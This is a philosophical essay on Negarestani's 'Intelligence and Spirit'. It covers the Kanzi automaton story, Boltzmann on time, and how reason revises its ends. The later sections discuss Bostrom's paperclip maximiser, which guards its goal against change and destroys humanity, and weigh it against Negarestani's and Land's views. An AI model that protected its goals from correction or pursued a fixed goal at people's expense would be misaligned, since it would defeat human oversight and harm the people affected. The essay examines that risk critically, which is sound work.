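Kanzi then gets a device for making sounds and meets Sue and Matata, two automata that already speak. They make a particular sound when the grey item moves behind the black pattern. Kanzi learns to connect the sound with its own impression, so it now has a label for the impression and can be aware of having it. Soon their reports conflict with what Kanzi sees. For example, the grey item might vanish from Kanzi's view while Sue, on the other side, reports that it is behind the monolith. Kanzi can make sense of both only by treating its own impression as how things look from where it stands. It has begun to distinguish how things seem from how they are, and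 to think of itself as one viewer among several. Sue and Matata also talk about things that have no bearing on Kanzi's goals, so it learns that the world contains more than what matters to it. Negarestani calls a creature at this stage a CHILD, the philosopher Jay Rosenberg's acronym for "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree".

At this point each sound still stands for a whole situation, much as an animal's alarm call does. Vervet monkeys have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, so Le goes too far in saying that an alarm call does not convey what kind of predator is near or where it is. But a vervet cannot rearrange its calls to report that the leopard was by the river and has left. To make a report like that, Kanzi has to break its continuous noise into a small stock of distinct sounds that, like most letters, mean nothing individually, and then combine them. It can then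 say that the grey item was there and is now next to the monolith.

Kanzi's sentences become claims once it learns the scorekeeping that Ruth and Omar took for granted. It has to grasp, for example, that a red thing is coloured and not green. If Sue objects that the red has blue mixed into it, and Kanzi agrees, it has to call the thing purple and accept different consequences. In a passage that Moynihan quotes, the "it" that thinks has become an "I, or we" by the end of Kanzi's education.

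### Could Kanzi have learned alone?

Negarestani thinks that Kanzi could not have got this far without other speakers. Alone, it might expect the grey item on the left, see it on the right and adjust without finding out that it had been wrong. To find that out, Kanzi must treat the earlier expectation and the later sighting as claims about the same world that cannot both be true. Negarestani holds that it can do this only by modelling its private states on a public language. Without one, whatever seemed right to Kanzi at the time would count as right.

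The difficulty is with the claim that only other speakers can give a mind a standard for correcting its impressions. Imagine a robot without language that maps a warehouse by driving around it. It compares readings taken from many positions, keeps a single map, and discounts a reading when most of the others conflict with it. Negarestani can reply that the engineers judge the reading to be mistaken, while the robot merely gives it less weight. That may be right, but it doesn't show that turning weighting into judging requires a second speaker. The argument does show that Kanzi needs some standard besides its latest impression. Other speakers can provide one, and every human child gets it from them.

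Negarestani also acknowledges a gap in the story. In Urbanomic's *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, an excerpt from the sixth chapter, he admits to a "sleight of hand". Because Sue and Matata already speak, he has assumed what he set out to construct. He points out that human teachers could replace them, which makes the story acceptable as an account of how a newcomer joins a language but leaves open how the language came to exist.

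To fill the gap, Negarestani describes a group of automata that reuse one another's noises until they settle on a small stock of distinct sounds, which do not yet represent anything. In Le's summary, Kanzi then learns what combinations of these sounds mean by interacting with Sue and Matata. So the account again relies on competent speakers at the step that most needed explaining, where regular noises become correct or incorrect ones.

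### Boltzmann and the direction of time

Sue could correct Kanzi because she was standing somewhere else. Conversation is less helpful for correcting a peculiarity that everyone shares. For example, we all remember the past and not the future, which makes it easy to assume that time itself runs in one direction. Negarestani devotes a chapter to this assumption, using the work of the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann.

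Milk stirred into coffee does not separate again. Physicists describe the mixing as a rise in *entropy*, which roughly measures how many arrangements of the molecules would look the same to us. Far more arrangements leave the milk mixed than separate. But the laws of motion for individual molecules work the same forwards and backwards in time. A film of two molecules colliding looks just as plausible played backwards, whereas a film of milk mixing into coffee does not.

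Boltzmann tried to derive the one-way behaviour from the two-way laws. He divided the possible positions and velocities of gas molecules into small cells and worked out how collisions would move molecules from one cell to another. He found that a quantity called H, which corresponds to entropy with its sign reversed, would decrease whatever the initial distribution. But he had assumed that two molecules that are about to collide have unrelated velocities. If f(v) gives the distribution of velocities in the gas, and f₂ the joint distribution for such a pair, the assumption is

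f₂(v₁, v₂) = f(v₁) · f(v₂).

If he had instead assumed this about molecules that have just collided, the same calculation would have shown entropy falling. The direction of time came from the assumption, which seemed harmless because we expect things that have never interacted to be unconnected.

Boltzmann later saw a deeper problem. A half-mixed cup of coffee will probably be more mixed in a minute, because most of the arrangements it could take are mixed. By the same reasoning, it was probably more mixed a minute ago, but we know it wasn't. So physicists have to explain why entropy was so low in the past, more than why it rises. Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole has no direction of time. Living beings call the direction towards less probable states "the past", much as people anywhere on Earth call the direction towards its centre "down".

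Negarestani concludes that people often treat a feature of their own standpoint as a feature of the world, then use it to explain other things even though it needs explaining itself. In the talk, he distinguishes two versions of this point as it applies to time. The modest version is that we cannot infer from our experience of time passing that time itself passes. In the version he calls "sinister", scientists' ideas of cause and initial condition may carry the same bias, in which case parts of physics, biology and cognitive science would need major revision.

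The modest version is hard to fault, but the sinister version needs more support than Boltzmann's case gives it. Many physicists trace the difference between past and future to a state of very low entropy in the early universe. If they are right, the difference is a fact about the part of the universe we live in, not just about us. "Down" is similar. Cups dropped in London and Sydney fall in different directions, but both fall. People who thought "down" was the same direction everywhere had noticed something real about where they lived and wrongly assumed it held everywhere else.

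Equations that treat both directions of time alike let Boltzmann ask a question that is awkward to put in a language full of tenses, and Negarestani thinks new formal languages could let us think much that we can't think now. But little else changed for Boltzmann himself, who still remembered the past and not the future. Introducing the book at its launch, in a conversation with Negarestani, Mackay says that changes in our self-conception "necessarily" transform how we act together. In Boltzmann's case, the change only gave a few people a better question. Mackay later adds that if we refuse the task of transforming ourselves, we admit that we are not interested in thinking, which makes the transformation sound more like a duty than a necessity.

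### What Kanzi's story can show

Negarestani is looking for conditions that any mind must meet. If Kanzi becomes a reasoner after getting memory, speech and company, that suggests they are enough, given everything else it was built with. It doesn't follow that a different machine would need them.

The story better supports the claim that something is necessary when we remove that thing from it. Negarestani would say that without Sue and Matata, Kanzi can no longer be wrong about anything, and a creature that cannot be wrong is not making claims. This argument is about what a claim is, so it would be just as strong or weak without the automaton. Imagining the automaton is useful because it makes skipped steps easier to notice, such as the assumption that the guardians could already speak.

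Negarestani calls this kind of thing a *toy model*, a simplified model that exposes normally hidden assumptions so that people can change them and see what happens. On page 139 of the book, in a passage that Le quotes, he describes his attempt to separate the necessary from the contingent as "incomplete at best and fundamentally crude at worst". In the talk, Negarestani says that people learn from a toy universe by playing with it systematically and then breaking it in the real one. On that view, his list of necessary features is a hypothesis, and a machine that learned to argue without ever having met another speaker would be strong evidence against it.

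What a mind needs in order to develop also differs from what it needs in order to exist. Moynihan insists that nothing can be intelligent without first having achieved intelligence. Suppose engineers make an exact copy of the adult Kanzi. The copy has never had a teacher, though it seems to remember two, yet it can defend what it says and explain why a purple thing is not green. Moynihan could say that it inherits the original's achievement, but the copy did none of the work itself, so an upbringing among speakers cannot be necessary for every individual mind. A mind must still be able to answer to others in a language they could share, but this is a weaker condition, and the copy meets it. So does a castaway who has not spoken to anyone for years.

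### Does the loop reach purposes?

The clerks changed how they calculated and what they believed about calculating, but they wanted correct totals all along. Boltzmann also still wanted a complete description of physical processes. A sceptic who thinks people only ever use reason to find better means to existing aims could accept both stories.

Kanzi acquires a new preference that nothing in its education explains. It begins with a drive to preserve itself. By the end of its education, in a passage that Moynihan quotes, it "prefers to foray out into the open" and toast a marshmallow under the stars over a fire it has made, which is not especially safe. Its education has taught it to name the fire, to say where it was, and to infer that something red is coloured. Moynihan connects the preference to Kanzi's new freedom with the word "thus", which he supplies in square brackets.

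The loop helps explain some changes of purpose. It can remove an aim that rested on a false self-image, as when Gorard stopped thinking of himself as the smartest person in the room. It can also make new aims possible. Kanzi could not want to tell the truth before it could make claims, just as nobody could want to be a treasurer if no organisation had money to look after. But being able to want to tell the truth does not give Kanzi a reason to want to.

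Sorting the necessary from the contingent doesn't supply that reason either. Suppose Kanzi discovers that a mind need not have any drive to preserve itself. It then knows that the drive is optional, but not whether to keep it or what to replace it with. When Kanzi was wrong about the grey item, Sue could tell because she could see behind the monolith. It is much less clear how she could tell that one of Kanzi's goals was wrong.

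Negarestani does mean the process to reach purposes. In the second part of his essay "What Is Philosophy?", which e-flux published, he takes up Sellars's reading of Plato, in which the mind is both a craftsman and the material the craftsman works on. Crafts have recipes, and an instruction in a recipe takes this form:

(If one wants) to make an O, then in Cᵢ one ought to do Aⱼ.

In the instruction, O is the product, Cᵢ the circumstances and Aⱼ the actions. It gives no guidance to anyone who doesn't want O, so the recipe for a good life must also include things that are good in themselves, such as knowledge, freedom and general welfare. Negarestani says that thought progressively determines "its own means and ends" in accordance with its "rules and objectives". Thought must therefore already have some objectives when it starts choosing ends.

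At the book's launch, Negarestani treated the question of ends as belonging to the philosophy of intelligence, a level above the philosophy of mind. Kanzi's education mostly takes place on the lower level. The book also claims that reasoning machines would correct their ideals. To do that, Kanzi would need a way to distinguish what merely seems worth pursuing from what is. Sue and Matata have taught it to distinguish how things seem from how they are only for things like the grey item behind the monolith.

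## How reason revises its purposes

Suppose Kanzi, Sue and Matata share one charger. Kanzi's builders gave it a drive to keep its battery full, so it plugs itself in whenever the charger is free. One morning Matata complains that her battery ran out overnight because Kanzi had been charging since noon. If Kanzi answers only that it wanted to charge, Matata can say that she did too, and neither has a better claim. They argue it over with Sue and agree on a rota of eight hours each.

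Kanzi now has two kinds of end. Its *built-in drive* pushes it towards the charger whether or not it has a good reason to go. Keeping to the rota is a *goal adopted for reasons*, which Kanzi can defend to the others and would give up if the defence failed. The defence soon fails, because Matata's old battery drains twice as fast as the others' and eight hours isn't enough for her. They give her twelve hours and take six each.

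All three were trying to be fair, and no rota completes that task. When a fourth automaton moves in, they will have to work out again what fairness requires. Negarestani calls an aim like this *inexhaustible*, and his usual examples are truth, beauty and justice. Moynihan quotes his contrast with ends that are "exhausted once fulfilled", and his remark that intelligence acts from "time-general and inexhaustible ends, rather than towards them". The automata start from fairness and use it to find fault with the rota they have, rather than working towards a final, perfectly fair one. Equal hours turned out to be unfair only by the standard of fairness itself, and as Moynihan points out, falling short of such an aim doesn't discredit it.

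An end can be impossible to finish without being inexhaustible in this sense. A miser who wants as much money as possible will never finish, but he always knows what counts as success, since every extra pound counts the same. The automata, by contrast, changed their minds about what fairness was. Moynihan makes the same distinction between being able to have more and being able to be more right.

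The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl draws a similar distinction in *Self-Consciousness* (2007), between finite ends, which an action can complete, and infinite ends, which no action completes. Health would be an example of an infinite end, since eating one good meal doesn't complete it. Rödl also uses the term "time-general". The overlap suggests that one philosopher influenced the other, but neither Le nor Moynihan mentions Rödl. Moynihan instead quotes the German idealist J. G. Fichte, who wrote of a task that he must complete and never can. Negarestani and Rödl both draw on the German idealists, so the resemblance doesn't show how much one took from the other.

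### From a drive to a standard

Before Kanzi could talk, it went to the charger whenever its battery was low. Once it could talk, it could offer its low battery as a reason, but a low battery was then a reason for Matata too. They needed a standard that belonged to neither of them to compare their claims. With each correction, that standard became a little more distinct from the arrangements they had tried, until they could reject any particular rota and still aim for fairness.

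A sceptic will say that Kanzi has always wanted a full battery. It has merely learned that quarrelling with Matata could leave it without one, and the rota is a way to avoid quarrels. We can test this with a case where Matata is too weak to object, Sue is away and nobody will ever find out. If Kanzi still leaves the charger to Matata, the sceptic has to accept that it also has another desire, such as a desire to be fair, and can then dispute only where that desire came from. If Kanzi takes the charger, Negarestani has to show that it has reasoned badly. He can do so if Kanzi claims to be entitled to the charger, because it couldn't defend that claim to Matata, but this argument doesn't apply if Kanzi just plugs itself in without claiming anything.

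Negarestani explains well how a reasoner comes to be held to a standard of truth, but he needs something more to explain how it comes to care about justice. Anyone who makes a claim can be wrong, and so is already held to that standard, whatever else they want. Making claims doesn't commit them to sharing things fairly in the same way. Two burglars, for example, can argue carefully and honestly with each other about which house to rob.

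### Intelligence as a craft

Negarestani tries to supply it in the last chapter of *Intelligence and Spirit*, "Philosophy of Intelligence". He treats intelligence as a craft whose product is itself. A potter's skill goes into pots, but a reasoner who learns to reason better improves the skill she will use next time. The automata produced a rota and also became better at spotting hidden differences like Matata's battery. He writes on page 483 that mind is "the product of this ongoing craft", a line Moynihan quotes.

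On page 399 Negarestani says that intelligence involves "making something better". Moynihan's reasoning is that judging objectively means sorting right judgements from wrong ones, which means measuring them against something good, and whatever we can measure against a good can be better or worse. This is plausible for judgements but shows less about purposes, because "better" depends on what someone is improving, as when the burglars get better at burglary by studying locks.

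Negarestani therefore needs a good that isn't relative to a particular craft, and he takes it from Plato. In the *Republic*, Plato pictures knowledge as a line divided into four parts. The lowest part covers shadows and reflections, the second ordinary objects, the third the reasoning mathematicians do from assumptions, and the highest the Forms, such as justice itself. The Good makes the Forms intelligible, as the sun makes objects visible.

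The quarrel over the charger can follow the same route. At first, equal hours look fair. Then the automata learn the facts about Matata's battery and devise a rule that hours should be proportional to how fast a battery drains. Finally, they ask why need should count at all, rather than, for example, who did the most work that day. By then they are examining a purpose, which Kanzi didn't learn to do when it was taught to report on grey items and monoliths.

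Le interprets Negarestani's Good as the process itself by which people make themselves and the world more intelligible. *Reza Negarestani’s Intelligence & Spirit*, an overview that a reader wrote partway through the book, gives a similar account, in which humanity's calling is to work out what intelligence is and to build it, and only this brings people nearer to Plato's Good. The reader is unsure where Negarestani stands on moral realism, the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them.

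That uncertainty affects whether Negarestani can use the Good to condemn a torturer. If the Good is the climb itself, a torturer who comes to understand pain more deeply has also climbed. If people discover the Good by climbing, Negarestani can condemn the torturer, but he has to explain how people would recognise the Good.

### Why extinction is supposed to make no difference

In the chapter's final section, Negarestani accepts that all life will end when the universe runs down. Land, and Brassier in his early book *Nihil Unbound*, saw this as a blow to the ambitions of human reason. Negarestani replies, in a passage that Le quotes, that anyone who thinks so must believe either that thought exists to serve life or that physical causes already contain our reasons. He denies that thought serves life, since people can ask whether a theorem is true without asking whether it helps anybody survive.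 He calls a nihilism that draws norms from physical causes "an already aborted nihilism", since a nihilist who says that nature contains no norms can hardly derive one from the heat death of the universe.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks nothing is worth doing because it will all end. If the charging point will close for ever on Friday, Thursday's rota can still be fair or unfair. But the closure does change what the automata should do, because there is no point in starting a new battery for Matata that won't be ready until Sunday. It could change their deeper aims too. Someone whose main aim is for there always to be people has to rethink it on learning that this is impossible. Negarestani wrote in 2014 that prescriptions need descriptions to go with them. He can say that extinction alone is not a reason to revise thought's aims, but he can't exclude it as a premise in an argument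 for revising them.

As Le explains it, this independence means that intelligence is free to set its own norms, "including whether it cares about life or not". Negarestani sees this as freedom from biology, but it is also a warning to anyone who hopes that reasoning machines would look after living things.

### Can reason refuse its own objective?

In 2014 Negarestani wrote, without mentioning Plato, that reason's "main objective is to maintain and enhance itself." In the second part of the essay, he said that freedom, which he equated with intelligence, partly means maintaining and enhancing *the good*. He didn't explain how the two objectives fit together.

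Negarestani leaves it unclear whether reason chooses its own ends. He says that reason determines itself, which suggests that it does, but also that it has "irreducible needs" and that to be free "one must be a slave to reason". His account of "ought" helps to reconcile these remarks. He says that people generate an ought by explicitly acknowledging a norm already implicit in a shared practice. When a violinist agrees to play in an orchestra, for example, she makes its existing rule that players follow the beat binding on herself. Reasoners could give themselves an end in the same way, by accepting a standard they had already been using.

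Part of that standard is hard to refuse, since even someone deciding whether to give up reasoning has to reason properly until she has decided. But she can decide to reason less from then on. A dying patient may have excellent reasons to accept morphine, even though she knows it will cloud her mind for the rest of her life.

Negarestani could answer that reason belongs to a community and continues when one patient is sedated. That would show at most that the community has to keep reasoning going, but he also says it must "enhance" reason. A town that spends its money on a hospital instead of a university hasn't reasoned badly just because it chose the hospital. Reasoners must respect the standards of reasoning while they reason, but they may have good reasons for not making better reasoning their main objective.

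### Could a reasoning machine keep a fixed goal?

Negarestani makes his boldest claim about purposes on page 397 of the book. Le quotes him as claiming that machines with complex practical inference, concepts and autonomy would have ideals that are necessarily "susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason". Moynihan quotes a stronger claim from the same page, that an artificial agent with at least the full range of human conceptual abilities "can have neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers originally wired it to maximise paperclips.

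The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which becomes so much more intelligent than we are that it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including us. The example depends on his *orthogonality thesis*. bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, a set of anonymous reading notes, quotes him as saying that intelligence is independent of final goals, the goals an agent pursues for their own sake. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* contrasts this with Negarestani's view that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals without end.

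Bostrom and Negarestani disagree less than it appears, because they use "intelligence" differently. Bostrom, as Moynihan notes, defines it as a capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill in finding means to ends. Negarestani means the ability to give, ask for and act on reasons. A machine might be superb at finding means but unable to discuss whether its ends were worth having. Negarestani would say that it wasn't a general intelligence, though it could still destroy us in pursuit of a goal such as making paperclips.

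His claim may also be true by definition. In *Reengineering Philosophy*, the published conversation between Negarestani and Mackay, Mackay says that the book begins with an artificial general intelligence whose capacities would "at least, equal our own". We can revise our goals, so any machine that equals us can too. Similarly, if an autonomous agent is defined as one that sets its own ends, saying that it can revise them only repeats the definition. The more interesting question is whether concepts and practical inference would be enough for an agent to revise its ends, without assuming that it is autonomous.

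According to Le, Negarestani points out that people who tell stories about dangerous superintelligence already assume a machine that can appraise and revise values, organise its goals and improve itself. All of these abilities require self-knowledge, and so do negotiating, threatening and plotting. A machine that outwitted people in these ways would have to understand what they count as reasons, and so it could understand their objections to its goal of making paperclips. This is a fair complaint against anyone who imagines a machine that is brilliant at strategy but understands nothing else.

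But someone can understand a reason without being moved by it, as a con man understands what his victim counts as a reason. The machine could know that people want paperclips to hold papers together, and that there will be no papers once there are no people, and still keep making paperclips. Bostrom has also argued that such a machine would have a motive to protect its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if that goal changed.

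Human beings are some evidence for Negarestani's view. Evolution gave us drives to eat and to reproduce, yet people go on hunger strike and take vows of celibacy, so reasoners can override drives they were born with. But we were born with many drives and can set one against another, so we are an uncertain guide to how a machine built around a single goal would behave.

Even if he is right that the machine's goal is open to correction, it doesn't follow that anyone will correct it. Slave owners could follow an argument as well as other people, but many who heard the case against slavery kept their slaves because they had a lot to lose by accepting it. And a machine that needs a century of discussion to see that paperclips are pointless might destroy us long before then.

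Even a machine that did correct itself might not arrive at good ends. If it had the aims of making paperclips and saving steel, it could remove the conflict by dropping the second. Its aims would then be more consistent but no better for us. Good ends would be guaranteed only if all sound reasoning about ends led to the same conclusions, and neither sentence from page 397 gives a reason to think it does.

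Le nevertheless reports the upshot as "no need to fear a malevolent AGI", and Moynihan thinks that worries about brilliant machines with stupid goals are "likely overwrought". To be reassured, we would have to know that the machine will correct itself in time and that we could live with the result. Negarestani warned in 2025 that creatures who revise themselves can make better errors as easily as better truths, which is a reason to doubt that we could live with the result. According to *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, the book doesn't engage with the arguments of people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want.

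### Land's reply

Land also rejects orthogonality, but he expects the machine to end up somewhere else. Le finds the argument in *Crypto-Current*, a book about bitcoin that Land was publishing in draft on his blog in 2018 and 2019. It goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who pursues an end unintelligently will fail to achieve it.
2. Pursuing any end therefore involves pursuing intelligence as a means.
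3. Ends differ from one agent to another, but all of them require this means.
4. Therefore intelligence is what every agent really wants, and its particular ends are only means to becoming more intelligent.

On this view, a fully self-aware machine would realise that making paperclips had been an excuse for self-improvement, and would put all its resources into improving itself.

| | What intelligence is | What happens to the paperclip goal as the machine becomes more intelligent |
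|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Skill in finding means to ends | The machine may keep it and pursue it more effectively |
| Negarestani | The ability to give, ask for and act on reasons | The machine can question it and may replace it |
| Land | A power that seeks its own increase | The machine drops it and pursues more intelligence |

The two reviewers group these thinkers by different criteria, so their groupings are compatible. Le puts Negarestani with Bostrom because both deny that an agent's level of intelligence can determine what it ought to want, while Moynihan puts Bostrom with Land because both expect a machine that maximises something.

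Land's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. To pursue any end, an agent needs energy and must survive long enough to act. The same argument would therefore show that every agent's one real end is energy, and also that it is survival, which contradict each other and Land's own conclusion.

The difference between a means and an end shows up when they compete for time. Suppose a machine has 100 days and can make 10 paperclips a day. Each day it spends on improving itself adds one to its daily output, but on those days it makes no paperclips. If it improves itself for *s* days and then works for the rest, it will make

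(100 − *s*) × (10 + *s*)

paperclips. The total is highest when *s* is 45, which gives 3,025. A machine that wants paperclips therefore stops improving itself after 45 days. A machine that wants to be as intelligent as possible goes on for all 100 and makes none. Both needed intelligence, but only one of them wanted it for its own sake.

Land is on firmer ground if we take him to be predicting how such machines will behave. Suppose that improvements build on one another, so that daily output doubles with every ten days of self-improvement. The total is then

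(100 − *s*) × 10 × 2^(*s*/10),

and the best time to stop is around day 86. With 1,000 days available it is around day 986. For nearly all that time, nobody watching could tell a machine that wanted paperclips from one that wanted only to become more intelligent. Land's prediction could be right for a very long time, even though his explanation of it was wrong.

Le adds that a being which failed to cultivate its intelligence would probably be "selected out of existence". But bacteria have survived for billions of years without cultivating intelligence. Even if the claim were true of reasoners, we could infer from it only which of them will survive, not what the survivors will want or ought to want. Le is right about the more modest point that Negarestani's reasoners don't choose all their norms, because whoever adopts an end also takes on the necessary means. But they take on only as much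 intelligence as the end requires, and they can drop the means if they drop the end.

Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) defends Negarestani against Land and cites Le, but doesn't answer the argument about means and ends. It compares Negarestani's and Land's projects by their results. Land wanted to dissolve the human subject and, according to the essay, had no programme for what would come next. The essay uses the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's idea that when people break up one fixed order, another tends to close in on them. It cites a warning about this that the philosopher Manuel DeLanda gave Land at an event in 1994, and treats Land's later case for a state run like a company, with shareholders and a chief executive, as the outcome.

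Land's politics can't show that his argument is invalid. Triple Ampersand makes a more useful point in Negarestani's favour, which is that he relies on what Hegel called *determinate negation*, in which rejecting something for a particular reason points to what should replace it. When the automata rejected equal hours because Matata's battery drained faster, they already had a good idea of what to try next. Someone whose only aim is to increase intelligence can learn from a failure that he needs more of it, but not that he had the wrong aim.

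The 2014 essay is open to the same criticism. If reason's main objective is to maintain and enhance itself, it sounds much like Land's intelligence, which serves only its own growth. Negarestani can distinguish the two by saying that enhancing reason means making it better, not merely more powerful. "Better" can mean closer to the truth for beliefs, but for purposes it has to mean closer to the Good, and he still has to explain how anyone would recognise that.

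## What stays fixed through revision

A reasoner who gives up a drive, a goal or a picture of herself must rely on something else while doing so. Negarestani allowed for this in 2014, writing that inhumanism preserves certain "invariances", though he didn't list them. In the short summary, he calls them "normative (rather than causal-structural)" and identifies them with our capacities to determine and revise ourselves through theoretical and practical thinking. A brain or a genome could be replaced by something else that performed the same function.

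Negarestani also treats several other things as necessary, including a shared language. In the second part of the essay, he says that "necessary but revisable normative constraints" replace natural limits. Calling a constraint both necessary and revisable sounds contradictory, but whether it is depends on what it means for something to be fixed.

### Three ways of being fixed

An English criminal court has to hear evidence before it decides, because a body that convicted people by drawing lots would not be trying them. Hearing evidence is a *constitutive condition* of a trial. Justice stays fixed as a *guiding aim*. A court that commits an injustice is still a court, and judges have often changed their minds about what justice requires, but they still use it to criticise what courts do. The custom of judges wearing wigs is only *unrevised so far*, because trials would carry on as before if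 they stopped.

People who have only seen trials with wigs may think the wigs are part of what a trial is. Negarestani needs a way to catch this sort of mistake, and his argument suggests trying to give the thing up for reasons and seeing whether the attempt defeats itself. A woman who announces in fluent English that she can't speak English refutes herself, but this shows only that nobody can truthfully make that claim in English. She may still lose her English after a stroke, the language may change until she wouldn't recognise it, and billions of people speak none.

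| Candidate | Why Negarestani would keep it | An attempt to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| The capacity for self-determination | It is what he means by "human" | Ruth hands all her decisions to an adviser |
| Shared language and community | Claims answer to public standards | A philosopher argues that thought needs no language |
| The duty to repair incompatibilities | A commitment rules other commitments out | A logician accepts a contradiction |
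| The difference between norms and causes | Having a belief isn't the same as being justified in it | A neuroscientist explains "ought" as a reward signal |
| The link between intelligence and the intelligible | To be intelligent is to understand something | Someone describes a mind that nobody could make sense of |
| The aim of improvement | Judging means sorting better from worse | A violin maker decides that her violins are good enough |

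### Trying to give each one up

Suppose Ruth grows tired of deciding things and hands every decision to an adviser she has good reason to trust. She uses her capacity to decide one last time, and she doesn't contradict herself in doing so. She would contradict herself only if she gave reasons for the view that reasons never move her. So although the capacity to decide is a constitutive condition of reasoning, a person can reason her way out of having it.

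Negarestani also intends this capacity to cover purposes. A factory planner might correct any belief about steel, wages or prices when shown he is wrong, but refuse to discuss whether the factory should make paperclips. He still gives and takes reasons about everything else. His refusal may be a serious fault, but nothing in the test shows that he isn't reasoning. The test supports the claim that a reasoner must be able to correct its beliefs, but leaves open whether it must also be able to correct its final ends.

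A related rule in the 2014 essay is harder to defend. Negarestani says that people should update any commitment that prevents revision, or discard it if they can't. The rule is itself a commitment. If nothing could count against it, it prevents its own revision and people should discard it, but if something could, it isn't fixed. Reasonable people also sometimes block revision on purpose. Germany's constitution forbids parliament to amend away the principle that human dignity is inviolable. Its drafters, writing in 1949, soon after Nazi rule, had good reason not to trust future majorities with the question.

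Language is a harder case. In a passage that Le quotes from page 296 of the book, Negarestani says that any talk of truth, life or Being "presupposes semantic structuration", meaning that it takes place in a language. That is true of talk, but it doesn't show that thinking also takes place in a language. A philosopher can consistently argue in English that octopuses think without words, just as she can argue in English that some people speak only French.

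The British philosopher David Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets out a better argument from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. To believe something is to hold it true. Anyone who holds things true must grasp that they could be mistaken, and so must have the idea of a belief. Having that idea requires the ability to attribute true and false beliefs to others, which requires a language. Davidson supports this with the example of a dog that knows its master is home. If the master is also the president of the bank, Davidson thinks we have no way to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home, because the dog can't speak.

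The argument is weakest where it moves from holding something true to grasping that one could be mistaken. A dog barking up the wrong tree is mistaken whether or not it has the concept of a mistake. Davidson does show that we can't say very exactly what the dog believes if it has no language. On this evidence, language and community are constitutive conditions of arguing with other people, but as conditions of thinking in general they have only not been revised yet. Particular communities can change in any case, since Negarestani describes the boundaries of the "we" that reasons together as negotiable and open to construction.

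Ruth had to do something when she found that she held three claims that couldn't all be true, but not every reasoner in that position does. An author may sensibly believe every sentence in her long book and also believe that it contains a mistake somewhere, even though she knows these beliefs can't all be true. Physicists use both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although nobody has managed to reconcile them. The logician Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are actually true, such as the one that arises from "This sentence is false". All of them go on reasoning well because they keep the inconsistency from spreading to the rest of what they believe.

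Nobody can argue for the view that no claim ever rules out another, because anyone who held it would have no disagreement with a person who asserted the opposite. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that even the laws of logic might be open to revision, but in 1978 he concluded that at least one principle was exempt, namely that not every statement is both true and false. Accepting that some claims rule out others is therefore constitutive of reasoning, while Negarestani's stronger duty to resolve every incompatibility one finds is a good habit with reasonable exceptions.

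Moynihan defends the distinction between norms and causes as one between two uses of words, without claiming that the world contains two kinds of thing. A complete record of everything Kanzi has said would include its mistakes but wouldn't identify them as mistakes. That requires a rule about what Kanzi should have said, which also applies to sentences it never uttered. Moynihan acknowledges that natural laws apply to cases that never occur, too. For example, sugar that stays in the jar would have dissolved if someone had put it in the tea. So applying to such cases doesn't by itself distinguish norms from causes, and he also needs the older point that a norm still holds when it is broken.

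Suppose a neuroscientist argues that "ought" is only a name for a pattern of reward in the brain. She wants people to believe this because the evidence supports it. If "supports" just meant "causes people to believe", a successful advertising campaign for the opposite view would support that view equally well. So she relies on a difference between supporting a belief and causing it, a difference her argument denies. People can still change where they draw the line between what someone should answer for and what merely happened to them. Employers used to blame laziness when workers kept falling asleep, and doctors now treat some of these workers for narcolepsy, but the contrast itself remains. If it is only a difference in how words work, though, a nihilist who thinks that nothing in the world is really good or bad can accept it.

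Moynihan calls the link between intelligence and the intelligible the book's "core axiom". Suppose someone claims that a certain rock on the Moon is an enormously powerful mind that nobody could ever make sense of. If she says she calls it a mind because it can predict eclipses, she has named something it understands, so it is no longer wholly mysterious. If she can't say why, she has given us no reason to think it is more than a rock. A more careful speaker would say only that there may be minds we will never recognise. That claim is coherent, because an ability can exist even if some creatures can never recognise it, as dogs can never recognise a lawyer's skill at tax law.

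The last candidate is improvement. Negarestani writes in 2014 that freedom includes giving "the pursuit of the better" its own autonomy. A violin maker might decide that her violins are good enough and that she would rather spend the next ten years with her grandchildren. Negarestani could reply that she is still pursuing the better, because she has judged this to be the better use of her time. In that sense nobody who chooses for reasons can avoid pursuing the better, but the requirement excludes nothing, since even a decision to stop improving satisfies it. If it means instead that a reasoner must keep getting better at what she does, the violin maker has refused it without any inconsistency.

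### Could the list be wrong?

On page 23 of the book, Negarestani presents a mind as making progress when it revises what it once took to be necessary. But the people who drew up earlier lists of what is necessary were confident too. If minds have repeatedly mistaken local habits for necessities, the present list may contain a mistake of the same kind.

The best-known example is Kant's claim that human beings could experience objects only in a space that obeyed Euclid's geometry. In 1915 Einstein completed a theory of gravity in which space doesn't obey it. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued a few years later that Kant had confused two kinds of necessity. A principle can be necessary to a body of knowledge, in that nobody could do that kind of science without it, or it can be necessary for all time. Euclid's geometry was necessary to Newton's physics, and physicists dropped it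 when they replaced that physics.

This gives Negarestani a respectable meaning for "necessary but revisable". A constraint may be constitutive of reasoning as people now practise it and still be dropped when the practice changes. On this reading, which comes from Reichenbach, the core may eventually disappear altogether. Negarestani could also mean that the constraint is permanent but our description of it may be wrong, much as a mathematician can be wrong about a theorem that is necessarily true.

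We can challenge the claim that reasoning requires something by finding a being that reasons without it. We can also show that the argument for the claim shifts between two meanings of a word, as it does with "improvement." A more convincing challenge is a replacement theory that explains why the requirement seemed necessary. General relativity does this for Euclidean geometry, because where gravity is weak, its geometry differs too little from Euclid's for anyone to notice. A similar case against the language requirement would describe reasoners without language and explain why every reasoner we had met before them could talk.

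We have to keep the principle that some claims rule others out, because refuting it would mean ruling it out, which relies on the principle itself. The philosopher Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that such arguments show at most what we have to assume, which might still be false. Negarestani can accept this objection if he only wants to know what reasoners must hold on to, but he can't use the argument to show how every possible mind is built.

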